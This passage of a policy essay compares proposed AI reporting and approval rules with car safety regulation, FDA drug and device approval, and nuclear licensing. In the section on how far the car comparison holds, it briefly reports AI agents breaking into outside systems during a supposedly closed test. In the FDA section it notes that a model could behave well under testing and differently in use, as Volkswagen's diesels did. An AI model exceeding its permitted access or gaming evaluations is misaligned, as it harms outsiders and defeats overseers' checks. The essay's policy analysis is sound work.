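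Zoox, a rival robotaxi company, also certified its own vehicle and faced a federal probe, about three years before the Cybercab's. On 30 July 2026 NHTSA exempted Zoox's robotaxi from parts of eight safety standards, the first commercial exemption of its kind. Hunton's *NHTSA Takes Major Steps in Establishing an Autonomous Vehicle Framework* (2026) explains that the agency can issue "Operational Authorizations" under the exemption and expand them as the technology matures. Land Line's *Feds pave the way for more driverless vehicles* (2026) gives the limits as 2,500 vehicles a year for two years. With a quota, an expiry date and continuing conditions, the exemption is very close to a licence, even though federal car-safety law normally relies on makers to certify their own vehicles.

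Both companies faced standards that assumed a human driver. In June 2026 NHTSA proposed to drop the foot-pedal requirement for cars without manual controls. The cars would still have to stop within the same distance, according to Mondaq's *NHTSA Proposes Updates To Federal Brake Standards For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Until the agency finishes such changes, a maker of an unusual vehicle has to interpret the old rule creatively, ask for an exemption or wait. Under a self-certification law, a frontier AI developer would be in this position most of the time, because developers keep giving their models abilities that the people who wrote the standards had not seen.

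### Defects, early warnings and recalls

The maker's duties continue after the sale. A company that determines its car has a safety defect must report it to NHTSA within five working days under Part 573 of the federal rules. The report describes the fault, the number of cars involved and the planned repair. The company must also tell dealers and owners, and fix the fault free of charge, according to NHTSA's *Manufacturer Identification*. If the company does not start a recall, NHTSA can order one after giving the company a chance to respond. A car can comply with every federal standard and still have a safety defect, because the legal test for a defect is whether it poses an unreasonable risk to safety.

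Part 579 is meant to reveal faults that a maker has not yet admitted. Congress asked for it in 2000, after Firestone tyres failed on Ford Explorers and killed more than 200 people in the United States. Large makers send quarterly figures on deaths, injuries, complaints, warranty claims and reports from the field. Officials look for patterns in these figures, so no single entry has to prove that a part is defective. The drawback is that a maker need not report even a fatal crash unless someone has claimed that a defect was involved, as NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* notes.

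Recalls became NHTSA's main tool partly because its standards met repeated setbacks in the courts and Congress. Jerry Mashaw and David Harfst tell this history in *The Struggle for Auto Safety* (1990). Congress created the agency's powers in 1966 to force carmakers to design safer vehicles. In 1972 a federal appeals court sent back its standard for airbags and other automatic restraints, because the agency had not specified the test dummy precisely enough for different laboratories to get the same result. Two years later Congress overturned a rule that had led carmakers to install a device drivers hated, which stopped the engine from starting until people in the front seats had fastened their belts.

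Recalls met less resistance, since each one concerned a known fault in a particular car, and courts were used to deciding disputes of that kind. Mashaw and Harfst were not pleased with this result, because they saw little evidence that recalls did much for safety, whereas a good design standard could protect people in every new car. Their history gives some reason to doubt the fear that mild duties always lead to strict ones. The agency could set demanding standards in advance, but it spent more and more of its effort on faults found after sale because judges and legislators had made its power to set standards difficult to use.

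A recall does not guarantee a repair. Waymo recalled its robotaxis in late 2025 to update their software because they had been driving past stopped school buses. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* (2026) reports that NHTSA later opened an inquiry into the recall because most of the incidents had happened after the fix. Software updates make recalls much cheaper because cars do not have to go to a garage, but somebody still has to check that the new version behaves differently.

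### Crash reports for automated vehicles

The nearest thing in car law to AI incident reporting is an order that NHTSA first issued in June 2021. The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), covers automated driving systems as well as driver assistance that steers and controls speed while a human supervises. The company must report a crash within five days if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it and any of these things happened:

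- someone died or went to hospital;
- a vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user;
- an airbag deployed;
- a vehicle needed towing, if the crash involved an automated driving system.

Companies report many less serious crashes of automated vehicles the following month. The deadline runs from when the company learns of the crash from any source, including a news story, even if it has not verified the facts. Failing to report can cost a company $27,874 per violation per day, up to about $139 million for a related series of violations.

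NHTSA expects 110 companies to file 9,574 reports and updates a year, at about two hours each, for a total of 19,208 hours and $2.4 million. That is about 175 hours and $22,000 per company on average. The agency has an interest in a low estimate, but it has five years of experience to base it on, which the Commerce Department lacked when it estimated the cost of AI reports. The work grows with the number of crashes, so a small company with few vehicles does much less.

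The duty to report crashes has become lighter since 2021. Companies once had one day to report the most serious crashes, so they had to keep staff available at weekends and on holidays. NHTSA found that its own follow-up often came several days later, and that companies usually contacted it directly about a notable crash. In 2025 it extended the deadline to five days, stopped requiring reports from companies with nothing to report, and let one company report for everyone involved in a crash. NHTSA estimates that these changes, along with companies' greater experience, reduced the annual work, which had been 31,319 hours. The American states give AI developers 24 hours to report an incident that puts life in imminent danger. NHTSA's experience suggests that such a short deadline is worth the trouble only if officials are ready to act on the report promptly.

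Most of the information becomes public. NHTSA lets companies claim confidentiality for only three items: the version of the system, whether it was operating within its intended conditions, and the written account of the crash. California, by contrast, keeps AI incident reports out of its public records. Outsiders can look for patterns in the published crash reports, but they have to be careful because the reports omit how many miles each company's vehicles drove without crashing. NHTSA also warns that some totals exceed the number of crashes because several companies may have reported the same one.

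Some of the gaps are more serious. Condon reports that NHTSA is investigating why Tesla apparently failed to report crashes promptly. In a June letter citing a Reuters investigation, Senator Markey's office (2026) accused Tesla of promoting its driving software with misleading safety statistics, and said this exposed dangerous gaps in the data NHTSA collects. The order also covers only crashes, so it doesn't require a report when a robotaxi passes a school bus while children are getting off but hits nobody. AI laws that count an incident only if someone is injured similarly miss dangerous events that injure no one.

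The Cruise case shows the difference between requiring a notice and requiring a licence. In October 2023 a driverless Cruise taxi in San Francisco struck a woman whom another car had just knocked into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise's report to NHTSA left out the dragging. Almost a year after the crash, the company paid the agency a $1.5 million penalty. More than a year after the crash, it paid another $500,000 after admitting in a criminal case that it had filed a false report. California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which licensed the vehicles, suspended Cruise's driverless permits within about three weeks of the crash, which took them off the state's roads.

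### European type approval and the Volkswagen deception

In the European Union, the Cybercab would need approval for safety as well as emissions, so Tesla could not have put it into service in Paris or Berlin by certifying it itself. The maker applies to the authority of one member state, such as Germany's Kraftfahrt-Bundesamt. A designated testing body examines a representative vehicle, and if it passes, the authority grants a type approval that is valid throughout the EU. The maker then issues a certificate of conformity with each car, declaring that it matches the approved type. An authority may provisionally approve a new technology that existing rules do not fit, but the approval cannot apply across the EU until the Commission consents.

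Volkswagen showed that a maker can deceive an approval system for years. Starting with the 2009 model year, it sold diesel cars in the United States with software that recognised the official emissions test from signals such as speed and steering wheel position. The software ran the emission controls fully during the test but turned them down on the road, where the cars gave off up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The EPA had certified these cars year after year, and European authorities had approved others with the same kind of software. Volkswagen eventually said about 11 million vehicles worldwide were affected.

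The regulators' test could not reveal the deception, because the software was built to pass it. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by driving the cars on ordinary roads with portable instruments. They reported it in 2014, in work for the International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research organisation. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and offered a recall that did not fix the discrepancy. It admitted the deception in September 2015, after the EPA and California's air regulator made clear that they would not approve its 2016 diesels without an explanation.

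Both sides of the AI debate can cite this history. The EPA's approval gave buyers false assurance for about six years, and outsiders discovered the problem. But Volkswagen finally gave an answer because the EPA could refuse the next approval. If the law had only required the company to notify the EPA of its test results, it could have sent the same false figures and kept selling cars while it argued about them.

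The deception also worked because Volkswagen could predict the test. The EPA responded by telling carmakers it would add tests under conditions they would not know in advance, and in 2017 the EU began requiring on-road emissions tests for new types of car. EU law now also lets the Commission check cars already on the market and fine makers up to €30,000 for each car that breaks the rules. The American government keeps its benchmark of AI hacking ability secret, which guards against the same problem.

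### Innovation under the car rules

The best-known evidence that car regulation can encourage invention concerns emissions. The Clean Air Act of 1970 required carmakers to cut the main exhaust pollutants by about 90% within a few years, and they said they did not know how. The deadlines slipped, but most new American cars had catalytic converters by the 1975 model year. In *Linking Induced Technological Change, and Environmental Regulation* (2011), Jaegul Lee, Francisco Veloso and David Hounshell examined American patents on emission-control technology over nearly three decades from 1970 and found that stricter standards led carmakers and their suppliers to patent more.

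This is good evidence against the claim that mandatory rules always suppress innovation. It is much weaker evidence about the effect of requiring approval, even though this part of car law requires it. A demanding limit on pollution pushed companies to invent, and they might also have met that limit under self-certification with heavy fines. Patents in one field are also an incomplete measure of innovation, because work on catalysts took engineers away from other work. A duty to notify the government sets no target for inventors to meet, so supporters of AI notification cannot expect it to have a similar effect.

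Comparing America with Europe doesn't settle the matter either. The big carmakers sell in both markets and design many models for both, so if Europe's approval system delayed a new feature, Americans might get it late too. Automated driving is a more promising test because companies have launched it city by city under different rules. Robotaxi services have grown in the United States while reporting their crashes, which suggests that companies can bear a reporting duty that takes a few hundred hours a year. But this growth doesn't show how many services there would have been without the duty, and the leading operators had wealthy parent companies that could absorb the cost.

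### How far the comparison holds for AI

Car law contains almost every kind of requirement, from a cash report to a licence, so a comparison with cars means very little unless the speaker names the duty. Each side can choose the requirement that suits it. A supporter of a light registry can point to the 15-minute form. Amodei cites cars to support a power to block releases, which fits the emissions certificate but not the safety label. The Substack newsletter decadeseven uses the comparison to argue that AI companies should face liability and correct defects as carmakers do, but it does not argue for advance notice.

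The strongest objection to the comparison is that the dangerous abilities of AI models are harder to measure than the safety of cars. American law requires safety standards for cars to be practicable and objective. A brake test produces a stopping distance, and two competent laboratories should agree on whether the car passed. There are few agreed tests for the dangerous abilities of AI models, and fewer agreed pass marks. Car regulators have the same difficulty with automated driving, the part of a car that most resembles AI. According to Hunton, the department announced a three-year, $5 million project in July 2026 to gather data for the first performance standards for automated driving. Paying passengers had by then been riding in driverless cars for several years.

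A second difference is that car rules mostly apply to finished designs. The VIN filing is due 60 days before sale, and the emissions test requires a vehicle. Makers have long had to submit fuel-economy projections before each model year, but they don't have to tell NHTSA when engineers start work on a new braking system. The 2024 proposal for AI would have required developers to report training runs up to six months ahead.

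The crash-reporting order makes this difference smaller than it looks. It covers prototypes on public roads, because they can run someone over just as finished cars can, but not cars on private test tracks. An equivalent rule for AI would exempt training and closed testing, and apply once a model can affect outsiders. But a computer with a route to the internet is harder to close off than a test track, and the OpenAI agents that broke into other companies' systems in July 2026 were supposed to be in a closed test at the time. This is an argument, with no close equivalent in car law, for requiring some reporting before release.

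Supporters of notification can also answer the objection about standards by pointing out that NHTSA can keep a list of carmakers without deciding what makes a car safe, and that a company can report a defect that no standard mentions. Crash reporting for automated vehicles began in 2021 even though performance standards are still years away, and officials have used defect investigations and recalls in the meantime. The reports work without a standard because their triggers, such as a hospital visit or an inflated airbag, are easy to observe and do not require anyone to judge how well the software drove. AI laws could use similar triggers, such as a model entering an outside computer system without permission, whether or not anyone was hurt.

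That answer covers identification and incident reports but not approval, because officials who can refuse a product need a standard to judge it against. The EPA can turn down a car that emits too many grams of nitrogen oxides per mile, and the maker can check the measurement. Officials can still approve a product without a numerical limit, as the Zoox exemption shows, but they have to weigh each company's evidence individually. Zoox received its exemption about three years after the federal probe into its vehicle began, though it was still developing its service for part of that time. Few AI developers could wait even nine months to release a model.

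## Drugs and medical devices: from notification to approval

Between 1938 and 1962, an American drug company could sell a new medicine if it applied to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the agency did not object in time. Since 1962, the company has needed the FDA's approval. Economists have argued about the effects of that change for half a century, and it is the obvious precedent for anyone who fears or hopes that AI notification requirements will become approval requirements.

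### The 60-day clock of 1938

Under the federal drug law of 1906, officials could inspect medicines and remove bad ones only after they had gone on sale (Carpenter and Ezell, *An FDA for AI?*, 2024). In 1937 the S.E. Massengill Company began selling a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a common treatment for strep throat. The company had checked the liquid's flavour, appearance and fragrance, but not whether it was toxic. It contained diethylene glycol, a poison used in antifreeze. More than 100 people had died by the time inspectors recovered the last of it, according to *Certified Safe* (2024), a report that proposes an approval system for AI.

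Congress responded in 1938 with a law that required companies to send the FDA evidence of a new drug's safety before selling it. According to *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, 1978), a company could automatically sell the drug if the agency didn't reject it within 60 days. *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (Peltzman, 1973) gives the limit as 180 days. Both figures are right, because the FDA could extend the 60 days to a maximum of 180.

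This was notification with a waiting period. If the agency did not refuse a drug before the period ended, the company could sell it. But officials could send back an application they found incomplete, and the period started again when the company resubmitted it. By the end of the 1950s, an average review took about seven months.

Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, used that power to hold back thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Starting in September 1960, she kept asking for more evidence until late 1961, when European doctors linked the drug to severe birth defects. Thalidomide never went on sale in the United States, but the company had given it to American doctors as an experimental drug, and *Certified Safe* counts 17 affected births in the country. An article from the Cato Institute describes experimental use at the time as almost free of government control. The harm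 therefore came through a gap in the rules for trials, not a failure of the waiting period.

### What Congress changed in 1962

Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding hearings since 1959 on a different complaint, that companies charged high prices for new drugs of doubtful value. Peltzman doubts that his bill would have passed without thalidomide. The amendments that Congress adopted in 1962 made four main changes:

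- companies had to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe;
- the FDA gained control over tests on people;
- the FDA could restrict what companies claimed in their advertising;
- a drug no longer went on sale automatically when the agency's time ran out.

The law still requires the FDA to act within 180 days, but if the agency misses that deadline, the company must keep waiting for approval before it can sell the drug. Before 1962, an overworked agency that missed its deadline risked losing its chance to object.

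Critics who expect AI notification to become licensing can fairly cite this history, and Congress later made a similar change to the law on new chemicals. However, American officials could already refuse a drug under the 1938 law, so the amendments greatly strengthened an existing veto rather than turning a plain duty to inform into one. Officials also seem to have been widening that power themselves. A former administrator quoted in the Cato article said that the FDA had announced before 1962 that it would consider whether a lifesaving drug worked when judging its safety. The agency still could not demand evidence of effectiveness.

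### The two gates today

A new drug now passes through two gates, and only the second is a full approval.

| | Investigational application | New drug application |
|---|---|---|
| When the company files | Before the first tests on people | Before sale |
| What it files | Animal results, manufacturing details and a plan for human trials | The full results of the trials, manufacturing data and a proposed label |
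| If the FDA says nothing | Trials may begin after 30 days | The drug stays off the market |
| How the FDA can stop it | By ordering a hold, before or during the trials | By refusing approval |

A company that files an investigational application can still begin human trials if the FDA does not object within 30 days. It files before anyone knows whether the drug will succeed, and most drugs do not. Grabowski and colleagues cite a survey of 15 large firms in which only 7.1% of the investigational plans filed between 1963 and 1967 had led to an approved new drug by April 1974. An AI developer that reports a planned training run likewise has to describe a product that may never reach the public. But Biden's reporting rule was lighter, because it had no 30-day wait and gave officials no power to order a hold.

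Between notification and approval, the company runs trials in phases, usually testing toxicity in a few healthy volunteers first, then safety and effectiveness in patients. These trials cost far more than the paperwork. The FDA takes up to 60 days to accept an application for review and, for a standard new drug, aims to decide within ten months after that. The fee for an application with clinical data was about $4.7 million in fiscal year 2026.

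### Peltzman's estimate of the cost

Sam Peltzman, then an economist at the University of California, Los Angeles, wrote the best-known study of the 1962 amendments. He counted new chemical entities, which are drugs containing a single chemical never before sold as a medicine, and distinguished them from new combinations and new brands of existing drugs.

| Average per year | 1951–54 | 1955–58 | 1959–62 | 1963–66 | 1967–70 |
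|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New chemical entities | 39.0 | 42.0 | 43.5 | 17.0 | 15.3 |
| Other new drugs | 303.0 | 351.5 | 239.3 | 120.0 | 68.8 |

The average fell from 41.5 new chemical entities a year in 1951–62 to 16.1 in 1963–70. To find out how much of this was due to the law, Peltzman needed an estimate of what would have happened without it. He assumed that companies want a certain number of drugs on the market, depending on the demand for medicines, and that each year they close part of the gap between that number and the drugs they already have:

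New drugs this year = k × (number of drugs wanted − number already developed)

Peltzman measured demand by the number of prescriptions sold and the amount spent on doctors about two years earlier. Using data for 1948–62, he estimated that k was about 0.67, so companies closed roughly two-thirds of the gap each year. With later figures for demand, the equation predicted 41 new chemical entities a year after 1962, about 25 more than companies introduced. He attributed the entire shortfall to the amendments.

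Fewer new drugs could have been a good result if the missing ones were useless. Peltzman tested this by looking at how demand for new drugs changed after their launch. If advertising had misled doctors before 1962, they should have prescribed less of a new drug as they learned how well it worked. He found that the waste avoided was much smaller than the value of the drugs patients had lost, and ratings by medical experts did not change that conclusion. He estimated that the net loss was equivalent to a 5–10% tax on drug purchases.

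That figure leaves out the amendments' effect on safety, which Peltzman examined in a longer study. The omission is serious if the figure is used in a debate about AI, where the case for regulation rests mainly on rare disasters.

### The decline before 1962 and in other countries

The number of new chemical entities was already falling before the law changed, from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before Congress passed the amendments. This drop doesn't show in the table's four-year averages. Peltzman attributed it to demand and the large stock of recent drugs, and his equation follows it closely. But he had only 15 years of data and left out anything that might have made drugs harder to discover.

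Grabowski and colleagues listed four explanations that compete with tighter regulation:

- companies had stopped introducing only minor or ineffective drugs;
- the discoveries of the 1950s had used up the easiest opportunities for research;
- thalidomide had made companies and doctors more cautious, whatever the law said;
- advances in toxicology had made safety testing more expensive.

They found little support for the idea that only poor drugs had disappeared. New chemical entities introduced in 1957–61 made up 20% of drug sales at the end of that period, while those introduced in 1967–71 made up only 5.5% at the end of theirs. Expert ratings suggested that, both before and after the law, fewer than 10% of new drugs were ineffective.

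Alexander Schmidt, who ran the FDA in the 1970s, favoured the explanation that research opportunities had been exhausted, and pointed out that new drugs had also become rarer in England, France and Germany. Martin Baily, an economist, had tried to separate the effects of regulation and exhausted opportunities by relating the number of new drugs to earlier research spending, and his estimates implied that both mattered. When Grabowski and colleagues extended his data from 1969 to 1974, the effect of regulation remained, but the measure of exhausted opportunities no longer had a statistically significant effect.

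They therefore used Britain as a comparison. British companies faced the same scientific problems, and British families had also suffered from thalidomide. In 1963 Britain introduced safety reviews before sale, similar to those the United States had required since 1938, but it did not demand formal proof of effectiveness until 1971. If American productivity fell further than British productivity in the 1960s, the 1962 amendments could reasonably explain the additional fall.

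The researchers measured productivity as the number of drugs a country's industry discovered and introduced per dollar or pound of research. Over the decade, it fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. On these figures, American regulation roughly doubled the research cost of a new drug, while other causes roughly tripled it.

The comparison with Britain is likely to understate the effect of the American law. British companies also wanted to sell in America, so the law probably raised their costs too, and Britain tightened its own rules in 1963. Even so, the British result makes it hard to accept either Peltzman's claim that the amendments explain the whole decline or Schmidt's view that regulation had little to do with it.

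### Faster reviews under user fees

In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees to pay for more reviewers, and the agency agreed to deadlines in return. Over the next decade, typical approval times fell from roughly two years to little more than one. Because the standards for approval stayed much the same, researchers could study the harm from delay separately from the burden of testing.

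Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008) estimated in *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA* that earlier access to drugs saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, and that drugs companies later withdrew for safety reasons caused the loss of at most about 56,000. These estimates suggest that much of the earlier delay did not benefit patients.

Deadlines can also distort decisions. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found more safety problems among drugs the FDA approved in the two months before a deadline than among those it approved at other times. FDA staff disputed some of the data. If the finding is right, a waiting period for AI models should let officials extend it for a stated reason, as the 1938 law did, so they do not have to choose between a rushed approval and a refusal.

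Casey Mulligan's *Peltzman Revisited* adds two recent cases. After 2017, when Congress renewed the fee system for generic drugs and regulators eased barriers to making them, many more manufacturers entered the market and prices fell. Mulligan estimates that cheap copies discouraged some invention by making new drugs less profitable, but that patients still gained overall. He also finds very large net benefits from the accelerated approval of Covid-19 vaccines in 2020. The FDA could still have refused those vaccines, so this case is better evidence for speeding up approval than for abolishing it.

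### The 510(k) notification for medical devices

Medical devices are a second example of notification becoming a form of approval. In 1976 Congress gave the FDA control over them and divided them into three classes by risk. Section 510(k) required makers to notify the agency 90 days before putting a device on the market, and the filing is still called a "premarket notification". But since 1990 makers have had to wait for the FDA to find "by order" that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The FDA calls this order clearance.

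The classes now correspond to three very different requirements:

- **Class I**, the lowest risk, generally requires only that the maker register its facility.
- **Class II**, moderate risk, usually requires clearance under section 510(k).
- **Class III**, the highest risk, generally requires full approval supported by clinical evidence.

*Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers 2025) cites a survey in which companies put the average cost of FDA requirements at $24 million for a device that needs clearance and $75 million for one that needs full approval. Clearance delayed the device by ten months on average. Most of the 204 companies were young, and they supplied the figures themselves, so these may be too high for an experienced manufacturer. Even so, the "notification" required for clearance costs far more than an ordinary notification would.

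### What the first entrant pays

Full approval is especially slow for the first company to introduce a new kind of device. Stern (2017), in *Innovation under regulatory uncertainty*, found that pioneers spent 7.2 months (34%) longer in the process than the companies that followed them, which implies about 28 months for a pioneer and 21 for a follower. Stern estimated that the delay costs at least 7% of the total expense of bringing a high-risk device to market. Earlier studies of drugs had found the opposite, that the first company had the advantage.

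The novelty of the technology did not explain most of the difference. Reviews became shorter once the FDA had published objective guidelines for a type of device, which suggests that pioneers waited longer because the agency was unsure what to ask. Small firms were also less likely to be pioneers, perhaps because they found it harder to finance a long wait. Frontier AI developers would face the same problem if officials had to work out how to test each new ability before a finished model could be released.

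The wait would probably cost an AI company more than it costs a device maker. Smith School of Business' *Counting the Costs, and Opportunities, of Medical Tech Regulation* reports that, for the first company to market a new kind of device, the delay takes up 16–21% of the time it can expect to have the market to itself.

Expected time alone on the market = 7.2 months ÷ 0.21 to 7.2 months ÷ 0.16 ≈ 34 to 45 months

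A device maker therefore has three or four years to recover its costs. If a frontier developer earns most of its return in the first few months after release, as Dean Ball argues, a delay of 7.2 months could use up that entire period. Drug companies can also apply to extend a patent to make up for some of the time lost to trials and review, but AI developers have no equivalent.

Grennan and Town (2015), in *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, compared device regulation in Europe with the stricter American system. American testing delayed new products and made entry more expensive, but it also taught doctors which devices worked well. In their model, based on heart stents, American policy was about as good as the best possible policy, and Europe would have gained from more testing.

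### What happened when the rules became lighter

Parker Rogers studied the reverse of the 1962 change. The FDA sometimes moves a type of device to a lower class, and he used these decisions to measure the effects of the stricter rules. Soft contact lenses, for example, moved from approval to clearance, and ventilator tubing moved from clearance to registration alone.

He compared each of these types with similar devices that the FDA did not reclassify, or reclassified only years later. The two groups had followed similar trends before the change, which makes it more likely that the lighter rules caused the later differences.

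| Outcome | Approval to clearance (Class III to II) | Clearance to registration (Class II to I) |
|---|---|---|
| Patents | Up by 140% to more than 300%, depending on the comparison | Up 62%, but not statistically significant in the preferred comparison |
| New firms entering | Up 600% in FDA records, from a base of 0.1 a year | Up 72% in patent records |
| Price of procedures using the device | No clear change | Down 32% |
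| Reported hospitalisations | A possible rise, without a consistent result | Down 61–71% |

The 600% rise was from a low base, going from one new firm every ten years to about seven. After devices moved from approval to clearance, submissions rose by about 850% among companies with little experience of the FDA, compared with about 50% among the most experienced. This supports the complaint that approval protects incumbents, because they have already learned how to obtain it.

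The improvement in safety after the move to registration is more surprising. Rogers attributes it mainly to the courts. Companies could use FDA clearance as a defence when injured patients sued, and they lost this defence when their devices moved to Class I. Large companies, which have more to lose in a lawsuit, improved safety the most. When the FDA deregulated another group of devices in 2015, their makers had already lost the defence, and safety didn't change detectably. A government that replaces AI approval with registration would therefore also have to decide whether injured people can sue. Approval that protected developers from lawsuits might give them less reason to be careful.

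These results apply to familiar products. The FDA chose devices that it already considered relatively safe, and only 12 types made the main move from approval to clearance. Rogers estimates that this move stops increasing the share of serious incidents once a type of device is about 30 years old, and that the move from clearance to registration stops doing so at 63 years. Even the oldest large language models are much younger than either age, and developers change them far more between versions than manufacturers change ventilator tubing.

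### Which costs belong to notification

Most of the burden measured in these studies comes from rules that go beyond a duty to notify. The 1962 amendments together required new trials, gave the FDA control over them and removed its binding deadline. Peltzman and Grabowski's team each measured the combined effect of these changes. A company that only had to tell the FDA about a new drug, without running further trials or waiting for an answer, would have avoided nearly all of that burden. Stern's 7.2 months were also spent waiting for approval.

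The 1950s offer better evidence about a filing with a waiting period. Companies introduced a record number of new drugs that decade under the 1938 law, so the system was compatible with rapid innovation, but nobody knows how many they would have introduced without it. The move from clearance to registration that Rogers studied is closest to the choice facing AI legislators. It shows that registration is less of a burden than requiring permission, but it does not compare registration with having no rule. None of these studies isolates the effect of the 30-day wait before human trials. An estimate of that effect would be the most useful number for anyone designing a similar wait for AI.

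Critics can still count some of the cost of approval against notification if they think notification makes an approval requirement more likely. Suppose an approval requirement would double the cost of developing a frontier model, as it roughly did for drugs, and a notification law raises the chance of such a requirement by 10 percentage points. Critics could then count a 10% increase in expected development cost against the notification law.

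Expected increase in development cost = 10% × 100% = 10%

That would be a serious objection to a form that takes a few hundred hours to complete. But the answer depends entirely on the 10 points, and the drug laws are only one case. Carpenter and Ezell, who have studied how approval systems develop, find no systematic evidence that regulation moves in only one direction.

### An FDA for AI

People had been proposing an "FDA for AI" since at least 2023, but the White House has denied that its June 2026 order creates an approval regime. Carpenter and Ezell define such a regime as one in which the regulator requires tests and uses the results to decide whether the company may go on to the next stage. These two features depend on each other. Because the regulator usually wants more evidence than the company does, companies test more than they otherwise would. They also try to keep a good reputation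 with the officials who will judge their next product.

This works for drugs because of conditions that took decades to develop, and frontier AI does not yet meet most of them.

| What approval needs | Drugs | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| A definite product | A molecule that stays the same after approval | A model that developers or customers can retrain or connect to new tools |
| Known companies | A named sponsor for each application | A few large developers, but possibly many small ones as training gets cheaper |
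| Tests that measure the risk | Long experience with liver damage and other common harms | Tests for dangers people have imagined, with few reliable probabilities |
| Testing that officials can observe | Registered trials, often in hospitals | Mostly internal tests with inconsistent records |
| Development that is hard to hide | Insurers and doctors rarely handle unapproved drugs | Large training runs need visible data centres, but smaller ones do not |

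Carpenter and Ezell think the most serious obstacles are enforcement and the lack of established measures of catastrophic risk. A model might also behave well in a test and differently in use, as Volkswagen's diesels did. Approval before release might come too late, because someone could steal an unreleased model, whereas a failed drug can sit harmlessly on a shelf.

Carpenter and Ezell published their paper in 2024, and some of these conditions have improved since. For instance, the secret hacking test under the June 2026 order would give officials a way to measure one of the dangers. Carpenter and Ezell expected such progress and suggested that reporting and incident records could help supply the missing knowledge. They also warned that the FDA does not always get the information it asks for. Five years after the FDA approved a group of drugs in 2008, companies had completed only 26 of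 the 85 further studies they had promised.

*Certified Safe* is more optimistic and takes aircraft certification as its main model, although it begins with the history of drugs. It would apply to models above a high compute threshold, in four stages:

1. Before training, the developer would need a "Training Authorization". It would describe the model, the timetable, the abilities it expected and its protection against theft.
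2. The regulator would monitor the training and list what the model must satisfy before release. The developer would plan an experiment for each requirement.
3. After training, the developer would run the experiments and the regulator would check the results.
4. If the model passed, the regulator would issue a "deployment card" with conditions for its use and continuing safety duties.

The first stage is stricter than its counterpart for drugs. A drug trial can begin if the FDA says nothing for 30 days, but an AI developer could not start training until the regulator had agreed. A 30-day rule would let officials review a project just as early while limiting the damage a slow or understaffed agency could do.

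In another respect, the proposal requires less than drug law does. A drug company has to prove that its product works, which was the main new burden in 1962, but neither *Certified Safe* nor Amodei's plan for mandatory tests would make a developer prove that its model was useful. AI approval would therefore be closer to the drug law of 1938, and Peltzman's results may overstate the cost of AI approval. But officials in 1938 could at least check whether a medicine was poisonous. *Certified Safe* acknowledges that nobody has a complete list of requirements for a safe model or reliable experiments to test them, and its most urgent recommendations are to produce both.

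In *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*, written after Anthropic announced Mythos, Ball objects to a single licensing body because the risks of a general-purpose technology are too varied for one agency to manage. He also expects AI companies and their opponents to put political pressure on the agency, and calls licensing "too deep a concentration of power" over such a fundamental technology.

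The FDA's practice supports Amodei's point about scope. It approves a drug as safe and effective for the particular uses stated on its label. A frontier model has no comparable list, because customers use it for everything from writing letters to controlling software. Amodei's answer is to limit the tests to four dangers, which would make testing much more manageable. It would not remove the political pressure, since a company with a billion-dollar product awaiting approval would have a strong reason to lobby the people deciding.

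Ball would instead pay for specialised government testing, require companies to be open about the most serious risks, and create a network of private organisations to inspect the largest developers. The inspectors would check whether a company's claims about its safeguards were true. They would have to use the same imperfect tests as a government agency, but a mistaken report would not by itself keep a useful model off the market or give a dangerous one official approval.

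## Nuclear materials: licences, registrations and declarations

Amodei compares today's frontier models with cars and drugs, but accepts that later ones may resemble nuclear materials and need a stricter law. Nuclear law itself varies in strictness. An American factory can own a gauge containing radioactive caesium without applying for permission. A country that enriches uranium must tell the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, but does not normally need its consent. Anyone who wants to build a commercial power reactor in the United States needs a licence.

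These rules began as something close to a ban. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the American government a monopoly over the material for bombs and reactors, and a second act in 1954 let private companies use it under licence. Since the rules did not grow out of a duty to notify, their history does not support the fear that mild duties turn into strict ones.

| Duty | Who acts, and when | Instrument | Can the recipient refuse? |
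|---|---|---|---|
| General licence | Nobody applies; the rules bind whoever receives the device | Permission granted to everyone by rule | Not user by user |
| Registration of stronger devices | Owner, every year | Registration | No |
| Specific licence | User or distributor, before starting | Licence | Yes |
| IAEA declaration | Government, before a new facility opens | Notification, with inspections | No |
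| Reactor licence | Company, before building and operating | Licence | Yes |

### Owning radioactive material

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) regulates civilian uses of radioactive material in the United States, although 40 states have taken over much of the work by agreement. The NRC oversees about 2,700 active specific licences, and those states oversee roughly 20,000 licensees (NRC, 2026).

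A specific licence is what most people mean by a licence. For example, a company that inspects pipeline welds with gamma rays must apply for one before it obtains its radioactive source. Officials decide whether the company can handle the source safely. They can refuse the application, attach conditions to the licence or inspect the company later.

The NRC grants a general licence by rule to anyone who properly receives a qualifying device. According to NRC guidance, "There is no license application for a general license." A drinks factory might hold one for a gauge that uses a sealed caesium source to check whether cans are full. People with no radiation training must be able to use such a device safely, according to the NRC's *General License Uses of Nuclear Materials*. The NRC or a state checks this before it gives the distributor a specific licence, so officials don't need to assess the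 factory.

Some general licensees must still register. NRC's *Frequently Asked Questions About General Licenses* gives the threshold for caesium-137 as 10 millicuries, a unit of radioactivity. The owner of a gauge at or above that level must register it every year, confirm where it is and who is responsible for it, and pay a fee. Laboratories that use certain radioactive test kits must send in a form and receive it back with a registration number before they may possess the kits.

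The owner of a gauge containing radioactive material may transfer it only to someone with a specific licence, such as the manufacturer or a waste broker, unless the whole site changes hands and the gauge stays in place. Within 30 days of the transfer, the owner must report the gauge's maker, model and serial number, the transfer date, and the recipient's name, address and licence number. Holders of the most dangerous sealed sources must report each transfer to a national tracking system by the end of the next business day.

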